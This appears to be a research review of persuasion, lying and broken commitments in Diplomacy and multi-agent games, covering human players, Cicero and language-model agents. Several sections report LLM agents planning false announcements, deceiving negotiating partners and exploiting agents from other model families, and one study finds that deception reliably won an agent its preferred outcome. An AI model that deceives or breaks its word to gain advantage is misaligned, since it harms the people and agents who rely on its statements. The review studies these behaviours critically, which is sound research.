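In the first case, Germany might ignore England's message and choose Sweden because Russia has left it unguarded. With AI agents, researchers can check for this by replaying the turn with and without the message. If Germany chose Sweden in 40 of 100 replays with the message and 25 of 100 without it, the message would account for only 15 of the 40 choices. This check doesn't work with human players because they would remember the turn.

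The formula misses the second case because it covers orders that Germany adds but not orders that it drops. An additional rule would count England as having persuaded Germany not to act if England objects to an order in Germany's plan and Germany then drops it. This matters in Diplomacy because many agreements are promises to stay out of a province.

Leaving out confirmed plans is a real weakness of the test when several parties compete for the same ally. Suppose France has spent the whole turn urging Germany to attack England, and Germany keeps to its original plan of going to Sweden only because England encouraged it. England has then changed what Germany would have done, but the test doesn't count this as persuasion. Leaving out confirmed plans does make sense if Germany would have gone to Sweden anyway.

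Threats and bribes pass the test because Germany changes its orders in response to what England wrote. It would be hard to exclude every offer of a reward without excluding most bargaining. Even England's offer to support the move to Sweden rewards Germany for doing what England wants.

Advice raises a different problem because its effect on people's choices is hard to measure. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 243 people traded colored chips in groups of three, with optional help from an AI system. In one version, an "advisor" proposed an offer before the person had drafted one. People who asked for a proposal sent it unchanged 70.6% of the time, but the experiment did not record what they would have offered without it.

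In another version, people drafted their own move before a "coach" commented on it, so there was a record of what they had planned. Only 30.5% changed their offer after the coaching. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept their first decision 96% of the time. These figures come closer to measuring persuasion, although a person who changed an offer did not necessarily adopt the coach's suggestion. People also had only 60 seconds for each proposal, including about ten seconds of waiting for the AI system.

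### Persuasion, deception and coercion

Deception means intentionally causing or sustaining a false belief, whether or not the listener then does anything differently. It can be a means of persuasion. England might get Germany to move to Sweden by truthfully saying that Russia has left Sweden unguarded, or by promising support it doesn't intend to give. The orders would be the same in both cases.

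Deception can also occur without persuasion. In Diplomacy, if Austria falsely assures Turkey that their border is safe, and Turkey believes this but keeps its army where it had already planned to, Austria has deceived Turkey without changing Turkey's orders. Attackers often want this outcome, because an ally who suspects nothing will leave its defenses as they are.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses "persuasion" more narrowly, for influence through information, arguments or framing, without lies or threats. It defines deception as feeding the target false information, and coercion as threatening and imposing penalties. By these definitions, England's threat to attack Denmark is coercion, not persuasion. The narrower sense is useful for comparing methods of influence, while the broader one suits Diplomacy data, where researchers can see that a player changed course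 but often not why.

### How truthful evidence can persuade

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) used the example of a prosecutor and a judge to show that a truthful speaker can shift the outcome in their favor even when the listener is rational and knows the speaker's motives.

The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and cares equally about both kinds of mistake. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. With no further evidence, the judge acquits everyone. If an investigation revealed the truth in every case, she would convict the 30% who are guilty.

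The prosecutor can do better by choosing a less precise investigation. Suppose it points to guilt whenever the defendant is guilty, and also in 3/7 of cases when the defendant is innocent. The results for 100 defendants are as follows.

| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 40 |

When the result points to guilt, the judge puts the probability of guilt at 30/60, or one half. She is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and by assumption she convicts. The prosecutor gets 60 convictions, even though the judge knows that only 30 defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximize convictions.

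The fraction 3/7 is the most he can get away with. If the investigation points to guilt for a share $q$ of innocent defendants, the probability of guilt after such a result is

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7q}$$

which falls below one half once $q$ exceeds 3/7. The judge would then acquit everyone again.

The prosecutor never lies or hides a result. He gains because evidence of guilt is just strong enough to make the judge convict, while evidence of innocence only makes her surer of an acquittal she would have given anyway. The judge doesn't benefit from the evidence, since she decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

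This result depends on commitment. The prosecutor must choose the investigation before he knows what it will find and must report the outcome truthfully, and the judge must know how the investigation works. If the prosecutor could announce any result he liked (cheap talk), he would always announce guilt, so the judge would ignore him and never convict. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the result still holds if the prosecutor may withhold findings, as long as the judge knows which investigation he chose and can verify whatever he does report.

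Negotiators rarely face such constraints. A company that wants residents to accept a plant could commission five noise studies and show them only the one that found the least noise. Residents who don't know about the other four can't discount the evidence as the judge does. And when the company says it can't afford more compensation, residents may have no evidence to check. Some practices come close to the model. Researchers register clinical trials before enrolling patients, for example, and a drinks company can run a taste test in public.

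The prosecutor in the model also cannot bribe or threaten the judge, or change the judge's incentives in any other way. Within those limits, 60% is the highest conviction rate he can get from a rational judge, because a prosecutor with less power to commit himself could not do better. A gullible judge might convict more often.

### People and Cicero in 24 games

To find out how often players persuade one another, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games of Diplomacy, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero playing the remaining countries. In total, people filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99. The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours, and told them in advance that they would face a computer. Games usually lasted 14 movement turns, each with ten minutes for talks.

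Before each round of talks, people entered the orders they were planning. Cicero chooses its moves first and then writes messages to fit them, so the researchers could log its plans directly. They collected 3,960 sets of planned orders and 27,665 messages, 20,270 of them from Cicero.

A parser, a program that turns sentences into structured descriptions of who does what, then extracted the moves that players discussed. The researchers trained it on hand-annotated messages and gave it the names of the sender and recipient, which it needs to interpret words such as "I" and "you". Its agreement with human annotation, measured on a standard scale from 0 to 100, rose from 22.8 before this training to 66.6 after all the improvements.

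People and Cicero both tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages. The table shows how often those attempts succeeded.

| Speaker | Listener is a person | Listener is Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People were about twice as successful as Cicero at persuading other people. Players became good at working out which opponents were Cicero, and they suspected it of lying more often than they suspected each other. Part of the gap may therefore come from players rejecting suggestions from Cicero that they would have accepted from a person.

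The sample is also smaller than the total number of messages suggests. People sent each other only 2,276 messages, so if 8% of those were attempts, the 21.1% success rate comes from roughly 180 attempts and fewer than 40 successes.

The researchers checked the persuasion detector against a sample of about 4,800 messages and found a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72. About one in five of the successes it flagged was false, and it missed more than a quarter of the real ones. It recognizes only suggestions of particular moves, so it can't detect one player talking another into an alliance. It also looks back only one message, so it will miss a plan that two players work out over a long conversation. If people negotiate this way more than Cicero does, the detector will miss more of their successes.

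Cicero won 20 of the 24 games even though it was less persuasive, so it is unclear how much persuasion helps a player win. In 180 separate games, Wongkamjan and colleagues had seven copies of Cicero play each other and let three of them communicate. Depending on the game, these three could write freely, send only content about moves, or send random messages from old games. They did not do significantly better with either kind of meaningful message than with random ones. The better kind added an estimated 0.2 supply centers, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

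However, these games provide little evidence about the value of persuasion among people. Cicero was the hardest player to persuade, so persuasive messages had less chance to make a difference.

### How much depends on the listener

People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, but only 8.6% of their attempts to persuade Cicero. Some of that gap may come from how the researchers recorded plans. A person who entered a rough first plan and later improved it could look easy to persuade, while Cicero's recorded plans came from its own search for good moves. But the listener also mattered a great deal in an experiment with simpler rules.

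In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) ran 1,049 two-party games among fifteen language-model agents. In each game, one agent, the holder, had $100 and was told to keep as much of it as possible. The other, the requester, tried to raise money for a cause and could use emotion, urgency or logic, but not threats or deception. Every agent played every other in both roles, which let the researchers separate the holder's effect from the requester's.

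Differences between the agents holding the money explained 47% of the variance in the amount given away, while differences between the agents asking for it explained 2%. Five extreme agents widened this gap. Three gave away almost nothing when they held the money, and two that the researchers had trained to persuade were unusually generous. Without these five, the figures were 22% and 4%.

Changing the appeal also made little difference. Requesters raised 19.8% of the money when they spoke for one identifiable person and 22.0% when they spoke for a group in crisis, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. The holder's response to the opening request did predict the outcome. The more often an agent refused that request, the less it lost overall (a rank correlation of −0.73).

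Training could remove this resistance. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 conversations in which the assistant always did the persuading and almost never had to refuse anything. As a holder, the model then gave away 84% of its money, up from 12% before the training.

In this game, the requester has nothing to offer in return. A party in a real negotiation can propose a trade, so its choice of words and terms may count for more than 2–4%. Even so, a success rate alone can't show how persuasive an agent is, because an agent that succeeds half the time against easily persuaded opponents may be no more persuasive than one that succeeds a tenth of the time against stubborn ones.

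### Eight negotiation tactics

Researchers have also examined which kinds of message are associated with success. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) studied 4,000 online games between people. They used Qwen3-8B, without the extra training described above, to label each message with any of eight tactics it contained.

To choose and check this automatic labeler, three of the researchers labeled 128 messages themselves. The model did best when its prompt included both instructions and examples, and its agreement with the researchers was moderate on average. It identified apologies and compliments well but personal thoughts less reliably. The researchers did not always agree with each other either, scoring 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

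They then compared each player's tactics with the number of supply centers the player gained or lost that year. The third column below gives the simple correlation. The last column comes from a regression that controls for how much the player wrote. A positive figure there means that using the tactic more was associated with larger gains.

| Tactic | What the message does | Correlation with gains | Coefficient, allowing for length |
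|---|---|---|---|
| Game move | Discusses the sender's or recipient's moves | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Rapport | Builds trust and mutual understanding | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Reasoning | Explains or justifies a move | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Sharing information | Reports on other players | 0.18 | −0.15 |
| Apology | Expresses regret about past moves | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Compliment | Praises the recipient | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Reassurance | Supports the recipient's confidence in their position | 0.15 | −0.25 |
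| Personal thoughts | Shares opinions or feelings | 0.13 | −0.05 |

All eight simple correlations are positive, but this may reflect how much players write. A player who writes thirty sentences in a turn will probably use more of every tactic than one who writes three, so if talkative players gain more centers for any reason, all eight tactics will appear to work. Once the regression controls for length, four tactics have negative coefficients, and apologies and compliments have no detectable effect.

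Li and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that appeals to logic and credibility work best and that players are skeptical of emotional ones. Reasoning, the only tactic they class as logical, has a negative coefficient, and rapport, which they class as emotional, has the second-largest positive one.

A strong position is another confounder. A player with eight centers has more units to discuss, more help to offer and more neighbors who want to talk than a player with three, and may also find it easier to capture the next center. A strong position can therefore produce both the messages and the gains, even if the messages persuade nobody.

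To allow for this, Li and colleagues compared eventual winners and losers when they held the same number of centers. With five centers, winners used tactics about 20 times a year on average, compared with 12.5 for losers. With six, the figures were 18 and 11. The difference was not significant at three centers, or at nine or more. Winners seem to communicate more in the middle of the game. However, two players with five centers can be in very different positions, since one may have a reliable ally and the other may be fighting on two fronts.

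The researchers also tried to predict from a player's tactics whether that player would gain centers. Their models were right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the more common outcome. Message length was among the features that helped.

None of these figures measures persuasion directly, because nobody recorded what the players planned before they talked. In one exchange that Li and colleagues present as successful persuasion, Turkey proposes that Russia attack Moscow and Warsaw, and Russia does so. But during the same round of talks, Russia had asked Turkey to support an attack on Moscow, so it may have had the idea already.

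The same study compared people's tactics with those of three language models. Each model took over a player's role at 1,000 points in the human games and wrote a reply to the last message. Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, came closest to the human mix of tactics. The furthest from it was a small Llama model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which often expressed confidence in the alliance without proposing any orders. All three models differed from people in how they used reassurance and personal thoughts. They also lacked the sarcasm and teasing of human players, one of whom wrote, "lol, as I said in the beginning, I expected nothing from you".

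Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 18,420 human messages from turns associated with gains in supply centers. The models' tactics moved closer to people's, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies, but on one measure of distance the improvement was only 2.2% for the DeepSeek-trained model and 0.7% for Magistral. The gaps in reassurance and personal thoughts remained. The researchers did not test whether the fine-tuned models won more games, and given the confounders above, there is no strong reason to expect they would.

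### Experiments that assign the tactic

Researchers can avoid these confounders by telling a player which tactic to use and keeping the position the same. Duffy and colleagues did this with language models in Diplomacy. They set up a late-game position in which all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve those relationships in a single round of talks. They ran 20 trials for each tactic and repeated the experiment with different models playing Turkey.

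Lying and sincere apology worked much better than reasoning or appeals to empathy and fairness. Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive models, while GPT-4.1-mini had little success with any of these methods. In the human games, apologies had no detectable link with gains once the regression controlled for length. An apology is likely to be most useful to a player trying to win over six declared enemies at once, which most human players are not doing. This may explain why the two studies seem to disagree.

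This result has two important limits. The same small model, Mistral-Small, played all six targets, and Sadab and colleagues give good reason to think that another model might respond differently in that role. Success also required only that a target change its private label for Turkey from "Enemy" to something friendlier. Under the stricter test, which compares planned and final orders, Turkey may not have changed what any target did.

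Smith and colleagues measured the outcomes of negotiations in which two agents arranged a meeting time for their users, and one agent was told to use persuasion (in the narrow sense), deception or coercion. Deception reliably won that agent its preferred slot. Persuasion and coercion also brought gains, but talks broke down more often, which largely cancelled out those gains. Deception may have done better because a deceived agent may not notice any conflict, whereas an agent that pushes openly for its own choice gives the other side something to resist. The result is worrying for anyone who hopes that honest argument will win out among AI agents.

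These experiments mostly concern one speaker and one listener at a time, even when the game has more parties. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested what happens when a listener can watch someone else being persuaded. They assigned 480 people to text conversations in which an AI agent argued for healthier eating. In three of the four conditions, a second AI agent joined as a fellow listener and at first raised doubts. It then either was persuaded in the third of five turns or stayed unconvinced.

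People changed their attitudes more when the second agent gave in than when it held out. The effect was largest when the person and the second agent had chatted beforehand. In a negotiation with public offers and votes, the first party to accept a deal might likewise make the others more willing to accept it. The comparison is limited because nobody in the eating experiment stood to lose from another listener's agreement. A negotiator who sees a rival accept an offer has reason to ask whether the rival privately got something in return.

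## Lies, deception and broken promises

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes so that the listener will believe it. A party deceives another when it intentionally causes or sustains a false belief, which it can do without making a false statement. A party breaks a commitment when it doesn't act as it said it would, whatever the reason.

A classic double-cross involves a lie, a deception and a broken promise. For example, Austria promises to support Turkey's attack on Rumania while planning to take Bulgaria, Turkey believes the promise, and Austria attacks Bulgaria instead. But none of the three implies either of the others.

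| Case | What happens | Lie? | Deception? | Broken commitment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading truth | Austria says its army in Serbia won't move to Bulgaria, and Turkey concludes that Bulgaria is safe. The army stays in Serbia and supports Austria's fleet, which moves from Greece to Bulgaria. | No | Yes | No |
| Lie no one believes | Austria invents a Russian plan to leave Rumania, and Turkey sees through it. | Yes | No | No |
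| Honest change of plan | Austria promises support and means it, then hears that Italy is about to attack Trieste and sends the army there. | No | No | Yes |
| Mistyped order | Austria means to support Turkey's attack but writes the wrong province. | No | No | Yes |
| Abandoned double-cross | Austria promises support while planning to attack, and Turkey believes it. Austria then thinks better of it and gives the support. | Yes | Yes | No |
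| Bluff both sides expect | A company opens talks by calling medium compensation its absolute limit. The residents know that companies always say this, and the company knows they know. | Disputed | No | No |

An honest change of plan can turn into deception. Suppose Austria sincerely promised Turkey the help of an army, but now needs that army elsewhere. If Austria has time to tell Turkey but stays silent so that Turkey will attack anyway, it is intentionally letting Turkey keep a false belief.

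Telling these cases apart often requires evidence of what the speaker believed and planned at the time, in addition to the messages and orders.

### Must a liar intend to deceive?

The traditional definition of lying, which the philosopher Bernard Williams defended, requires an intention to deceive. Thomas Carson and Roy Sorensen reject this requirement because of bald-faced lies, which fool nobody and are not meant to. In Carson's example, a student tells the dean that he didn't cheat. Both know that he did, but the dean punishes only students who confess. Most people would call the student's statement a lie, although he has no hope of changing what the dean believes.

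Carson concludes that lying means vouching for the truth of a statement you believe is false. In his example, a student lies without trying to deceive anyone when he denies cheating to a dean who knows he cheated but won't punish him without a confession. Jennifer Lackey replies that the student is still being deceptive, because he is concealing the confession the dean needs.

The two definitions disagree about the student but largely agree that the company's bluff is not a lie. The company doesn't expect the residents to believe the figure, and where everyone treats opening limits as part of the ritual, it isn't vouching for it either.

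A third party makes it harder to say whether a bluff is a lie. Suppose the ministry has sat through dozens of such talks, while the residents are negotiating for the first time. If the company announces a false limit to both, hoping the residents will take it literally, the same statement is a routine bluff to the ministry but a lie to the residents.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a lie has to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his captors that a comrade is hiding in a cemetery. He thinks the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade has moved to the cemetery. Carson's definition doesn't count this as a lie because it requires a false statement. For research on negotiation, the speaker's belief is a more useful test, because speakers know what they believe when they send a message and can report it before the outcome is known.

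### 842 lies in twelve games

In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) had people playing Diplomacy mark each message they sent as true or false, and each message they received as believed or not. The sender's marks identify the lies, and the receiver's marks show which lies the receiver believed. Together, the marks also identify honest messages that the receiver doubted. A truthful player can lose an ally because of such doubt.

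Over twelve games, players sent 17,289 messages and marked 842 of them, or 4.9%, as lies. In one exchange, Russia told Turkey that it would move an army from Moscow to Warsaw and another from Ukraine to Galicia, and asked for support. Russia marked both statements as lies. Turkey replied, truthfully, that it didn't mind helping.

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, who used the data to train a lie detector, sorted the lies by keyword.

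| Category | Keywords | Lies |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive moves | support, move, attack, retreat, convoy, hold, bounce | 286 |
| Feigned trust or loyalty | trust, friend | 28 |
| False excuse | sorry, busy | 27 |
| Withheld information | no idea, not sure | 24 |
| Other | none of these | 459 |

These figures add up to 824, which leaves 18 lies unaccounted for. The sorting is also crude. One player's false claim to be covering Marseilles, Paris and Belgium is a lie about moves, but it was counted as withheld information because the message began with "Not sure". The table shows that at least a third of lies mention moves, which makes them easier to check against the orders. But more than half of the lies contained none of the keywords, so the table doesn't show that players lie mainly about their moves.

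In one of the false excuses, a player apologised for orders that they claimed to have entered and then "forgot to change". A mistyped order is a legitimate reason for a broken commitment, which also makes it a convenient excuse to invent.

The marks are self-reports, so a player who misled an ally with a carefully worded truth could reasonably mark the message as true. They also record what a player believed when writing the message, not what the player did later.

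### Plan, announcement and action

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, recorded plans, promises and actions together in an experiment with language-model agents. They put five agents in a group, and each group played one game for ten rounds. Every round had the same three stages:

1. Each agent privately writes down the action it intends to take, what it will announce, and how it will react to the others.
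2. The agents publicly announce their actions one after another, each seeing the announcements before its own.
3. After seeing all the announcements, each agent privately chooses its action, which determines the payoffs.

Each agent then sees everyone's announcements, actions and payoffs. It scores every other agent from 1 ("will definitely defect/lie") to 5 (reliably follows through), and these scores become part of the input for its next plan.

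Comparing the three stages gives four possible patterns. Here they are in a game where each agent orders a cheap or an expensive meal.

| Plan | Announcement | Action | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Cheap | Cheap | Honest |
| Expensive | Cheap | Cheap | Planned a false announcement but then kept to it |
| Cheap | Cheap | Expensive | Impulsive break |
| Expensive | Cheap | Expensive | Premeditated break |

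The second pattern is the abandoned double-cross from the first table. A broken commitment is premeditated if the agent's private plan already described it before the agent made the announcement. Let $a^{\text{plan}}$, $a^{\text{pub}}$ and $a^{\text{act}}$ be the planned, announced and actual actions of agent $i$ in round $t$. The premeditation rate is

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left|\{(i,t): a^{\text{act}} \neq a^{\text{pub}} \text{ and } a^{\text{pub}} \neq a^{\text{plan}}\}\right|}{\left|\{(i,t): a^{\text{act}} \neq a^{\text{pub}}\}\right|}$$

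If agents break 40 announcements, and 30 of those announcements already differed from the plan, the rate is 75%.

The formula is slightly too broad when agents choose among more than two actions. Suppose an agent plans to catch five fish, announces two and catches three. The formula counts this as premeditated, although the agent did not plan to catch three. Shi and colleagues' written definition excludes such cases. To match it, the formula would also have to require $a^{\text{act}} = a^{\text{plan}}$.

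They used six games, with these rules for a group of five:

- **Diners:** each agent orders a cheap or an expensive meal, and they split the bill equally.
- **Bar:** each agent goes out or stays home. Those who go get 10 if fewer than half the group goes, and −5 otherwise. Staying home is worth 0.
- **Volunteer:** a volunteer gets 0. The others get 1 each if anyone volunteers, and −5 if nobody does.
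- **Lake:** each agent catches up to five fish. If the total exceeds 15, everyone gets nothing.
- **Public goods:** each agent has five tokens and puts any number into a pool, which grows by half before the agents share it equally.
- **Weakest link:** each agent chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and gets three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice its own.

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. They ran 18 conditions in which all five agents used the same model and 108 in which the group used a mix of models, and repeated each condition 20 times.

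### How often agents broke their word

The table shows the percentage of announcements that agents broke in same-model groups. The percentage of those breaks that were premeditated is in brackets.

| Game | GPT | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diners | 96.7 (over 99) | 26.7 (98) | 98.4 (over 99) |
| Bar | 49.3 (32) | 36.6 (74) | 98.6 (100) |
| Volunteer | 29.2 (4) | 61.9 (44) | 65.7 (87) |
| Lake | 74.2 (54) | 53.8 (89) | 10.1 (28) |
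| Public goods | 25.5 (92) | 19.8 (92) | 87.6 (95) |
| Weakest link | 15.3 (76) | 0.0 (none) | 25.0 (75) |

Each model's honesty varied so much from game to game that a single honesty score would be close to meaningless. Claude broke between 0% and 61.9% of its announcements, GPT between 15.3% and 96.7%, and Llama between 10.1% and 98.6%. The paper's summary gives a range of 0% to 98.6% "for the same model", but that combines Claude's minimum with Llama's maximum.

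Across the 18 conditions combined, about 79% of broken announcements were premeditated. GPT agents in the volunteer game were an exception. They rarely planned to break their word, but they did so in more than a quarter of cases. Calling these agents "impulsive" may be unfair. An agent that speaks first announces its plan before hearing the others' plans, but acts after hearing them. If it says it won't volunteer and then learns that nobody else will either, volunteering after all is an honest change of plan that benefits everyone else.

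The prompts also matter because they told agents to maximize their own outcome and reminded them that their final choice was private. The rates therefore describe models told to pursue their own payoff, and Shi and colleagues warn against using them as estimates for deployed systems.

Some agents changed a great deal over the ten rounds, as these percentages of broken announcements show.

| Model and game | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
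|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, diners | 90 | 97 | 100 | 92 |
| Claude, diners | 100 | 6 | 22 | 21 |
| GPT, public goods | 97 | 62 | 11 | 5 |
| Claude, public goods | 100 | 17 | 6 | 8 |
| Claude, lake | 95 | 76 | 48 | 41 |
| Llama, weakest link | 72 | 52 | 12 | 10 |
| GPT, volunteer | 10 | 19 | 36 | 33 |

Honesty mostly increased, with GPT in the volunteer game the clearest exception, but greater honesty did not always bring more cooperation. In the public goods game, each token in the pool raises the group's total by half a token, so agents who contribute $c$ tokens on average earn an average of $5 + 0.5c$. In the last round, GPT agents earned 5.03 and Claude agents earned 6.07, which implies average contributions of about 0.06 tokens from GPT and 2.1 from Claude. Both models had become almost completely honest, but GPT agents were truthfully announcing that they would contribute almost nothing.

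### The diners' game

GPT and Llama agents both broke nearly every announcement they made in the diners' game, but with opposite results. An expensive meal gives a diner 10 units of enjoyment and adds 8 to the bill, while a cheap one gives 5 and adds 2. If $k$ of the five diners order the expensive meal, the bill is $8k + 2(5-k) = 10 + 6k$, and each diner pays a fifth of it, or $2 + 1.2k$. Subtracting this share from the enjoyment leaves a payoff of $8 - 1.2k$ for a diner who orders the expensive meal and $3 - 1.2k$ for one who orders the cheap meal.

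| Diners ordering the expensive meal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each cheap diner gets | 3.00 | 1.80 | 0.60 | −0.60 | −1.80 | – |
| Each expensive diner gets | – | 6.80 | 5.60 | 4.40 | 3.20 | 2.00 |

A diner who switches from the cheap meal to the expensive one gains 3.80 and costs each of the others 1.20, whatever the others order. So a selfish diner always orders the expensive meal, and five selfish diners get 2.00 each when they could have had 3.00.

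GPT agents all announced that they would order the cheap meal and then ordered the expensive one, so they averaged exactly 2.00. Llama agents announced the expensive meal but ordered the cheap one, and averaged 2.99. Counting only broken announcements would give the two groups almost the same score, although the GPT agents defected in nearly every round and the Llama agents cooperated.

The agents' trust scores didn't distinguish the groups either. GPT agents gave each other an average of 1.17 out of 5 and Llama agents 1.07, both close to the minimum. The Llama agents rated one another as certain to lie, even though they were earning nearly as much as a fully cooperative group could. Their announcements were in fact almost always false, but that made them as informative as announcements that are almost always true, because a listener could reverse them.

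The Llama agents had no obvious reason to break their announcements, since each could have earned 3.80 more in any round by doing what it had announced. Their plans almost always described the break in advance, so the broken announcements count as premeditated in the sense that they were planned, whether or not the motive made sense.

### When different models share a table

Shi and colleagues then ran the diners' game with one agent on a different model from the other four. That agent announced first, and these are the average payoffs.

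| Lone agent | Other four | Lone agent gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| GPT | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| Claude | GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT | Claude | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A lone Llama agent did badly in both cases. It did even worse when it announced last and could see what everyone else had said, earning 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents.

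According to the researchers, this happens because Llama treats an announcement as a binding commitment, while GPT and Claude treat it as cheap talk. When the majority announces that it will order the cheap meal, the Llama agent acts on this and orders the cheap meal too. The others then order the expensive one, and the Llama agent pays for part of their dinner. If this is right, it is a serious problem for anyone who combines agents from different companies, because an agent that works well with others of its kind could be easily exploited by different ones.

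However, the payoffs don't fit this explanation very well. Suppose the other four always order the expensive meal and the Llama agent orders the cheap one in a share $c$ of rounds. Llama's average payoff is then $2 - 3.8c$, and each of the others gets $2 + 1.2c$. Both formulas match the payoffs when $c$ is about 0.31 among GPT agents and 0.52 among Claude agents, so the majority must have ordered the expensive meal almost all the time in both groups.

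But the Claude agents broke only 14% of their announcements in this group, so most of the time they said that they would order the expensive meal. The GPT agents broke 79%. Llama ordered the cheap meal more often, and lost more, with the Claude agents than with the GPT agents, so believing false promises can explain at most a small part of its losses to Claude.

The models also behaved differently depending on the group. When two Llama agents joined three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned higher payoffs, 4.38 to 1.53. Those payoffs imply that the GPT agents ordered cheap about nine times in ten, although GPT agents on their own never seemed to. A lone GPT agent that spoke first among four Llamas also ordered expensive only about a third of the time. The researchers advise people who plan to combine models to test the actual combination. That advice holds despite these problems, and they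 may even strengthen it, because nobody could have predicted the mixed-group results from the same-model ones.

The lone Llama's trust in its Claude counterparts rose from 2.08 in the first five rounds to 3.27 in the last five, even as it lost. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a thesis covering the same experiments, presents such cases as victims growing to trust their exploiters. But a score of 5 meant that an agent reliably follows through, which the Claude agents mostly did, and a party can be entirely reliable and still be a terrible partner. The hard bargainers similarly rated a saboteur highly because it predictably said no.

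One agent can also earn far more than the others without exploiting them. In the bar game, a lone Claude agent that announced first among four Llama agents earned 7.40, while the Llama agents earned almost nothing. But groups made up only of Llama agents also earned almost nothing, because they announced that they would go out and then stayed home, so the Claude agent took a seat that would otherwise have been empty.

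### Who gains from a broken promise?

A companion study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), sorted broken promises by their consequences. Nine models played the same six games, but for a single round and with announcements chosen by the researchers. In the prompt, the researchers told each model what it had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced, and asked what it would actually do. This let them test every model on every possible combination of announcements, 1,347 for groups of three to five. The "lies" the study reports are only broken commitments, since the models did not choose their announcements.

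On average, models broke 56.6% of the assigned announcements, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. To sort the breaks, the researchers first calculated how much an agent gains by breaking its word if everyone else keeps theirs:

$$\Delta_i = u_i(b_i, p_{-i}) - u_i(p_i, p_{-i})$$

Here $u_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff, $p_i$ is the action it announced, $b_i$ is the action it took instead, and $p_{-i}$ is what the others announced. Each broken promise was then checked to see whether it improved or worsened a measure of the group's outcome, such as whether the lake survives. The last column shows how often models broke their word in each way when the game gave them the opportunity.

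| Kind of break | Agent's payoff | Group's outcome | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | No worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rises | Worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Doesn't rise | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Doesn't rise | No better | 19.3% |

The rates don't add up to 100% because each has its own set of opportunities, and one situation can offer several.

Suppose three agents share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. One has announced a catch of two and the others four each. If everyone keeps their word, they catch ten, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. If the first agent catches one fish instead, the lake survives and the agent gains a fish, so breaking its promise is win-win. Catching none also saves the lake but gets the agent nothing, so that break is altruistic. If the agent catches three or more, everyone gets nothing, just as they would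 if it kept its word.

The term "win-win" makes some of the other cases sound better than they are. If the other two agents announce that they will catch nothing, an agent that promised to catch one fish and takes five also counts as win-win because the lake survives, even though nobody else gains anything. The measure also leaves out any damage to trust, which can't matter in a one-round game but matters a great deal when the same parties meet again.

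Selfish promise-breaking varied most between models. In the public goods game, breaking a promise to contribute is always selfish. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini broke their promises in 83% of situations. This is the rate expected if they broke every promise to contribute, since the assigned announcement in a sixth of situations was to contribute nothing. Qwen3-30B broke no promises, which may be partly because it calculates poorly, as it also missed many chances to benefit itself without harming anyone.

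The sorting depends on the assumption that everyone else does what they announced. In the volunteer game, an agent may break a promise to volunteer because it expects someone else to step in. If nobody else has announced that they will, the method classifies the broken promise as sabotage, even though the agent was only gambling.

### Is a written plan proof of intent?

Agents in the repeated games seem to plot to deceive each other. One objection is that a plan is only more text from the model and may not reflect the process that produces its action. Shi and colleagues accept this and describe their measure as self-reported premeditation.

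The experiment's design strengthens the objection. The first prompt asks separately for the agent's intended action and for what it will say in public, so an agent that is going to break its word has had to think about both beforehand. When Shi let agents talk freely in a simulation without required announcements, the premeditation rate fell below 5%. The software also shows agents their own plan again before they announce and before they act. An agent that reads "Intended action: EXPENSIVE" moments before ordering might order the expensive meal just to be consistent with that text.

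Copying can't be the whole explanation, because the plans had some influence on what agents did, but agents often departed from them. In 22% of cases in the bar game, Claude agents planned to do something other than what they announced, but then did what they had announced. GPT agents did the same in 18% of cases in the volunteer game.

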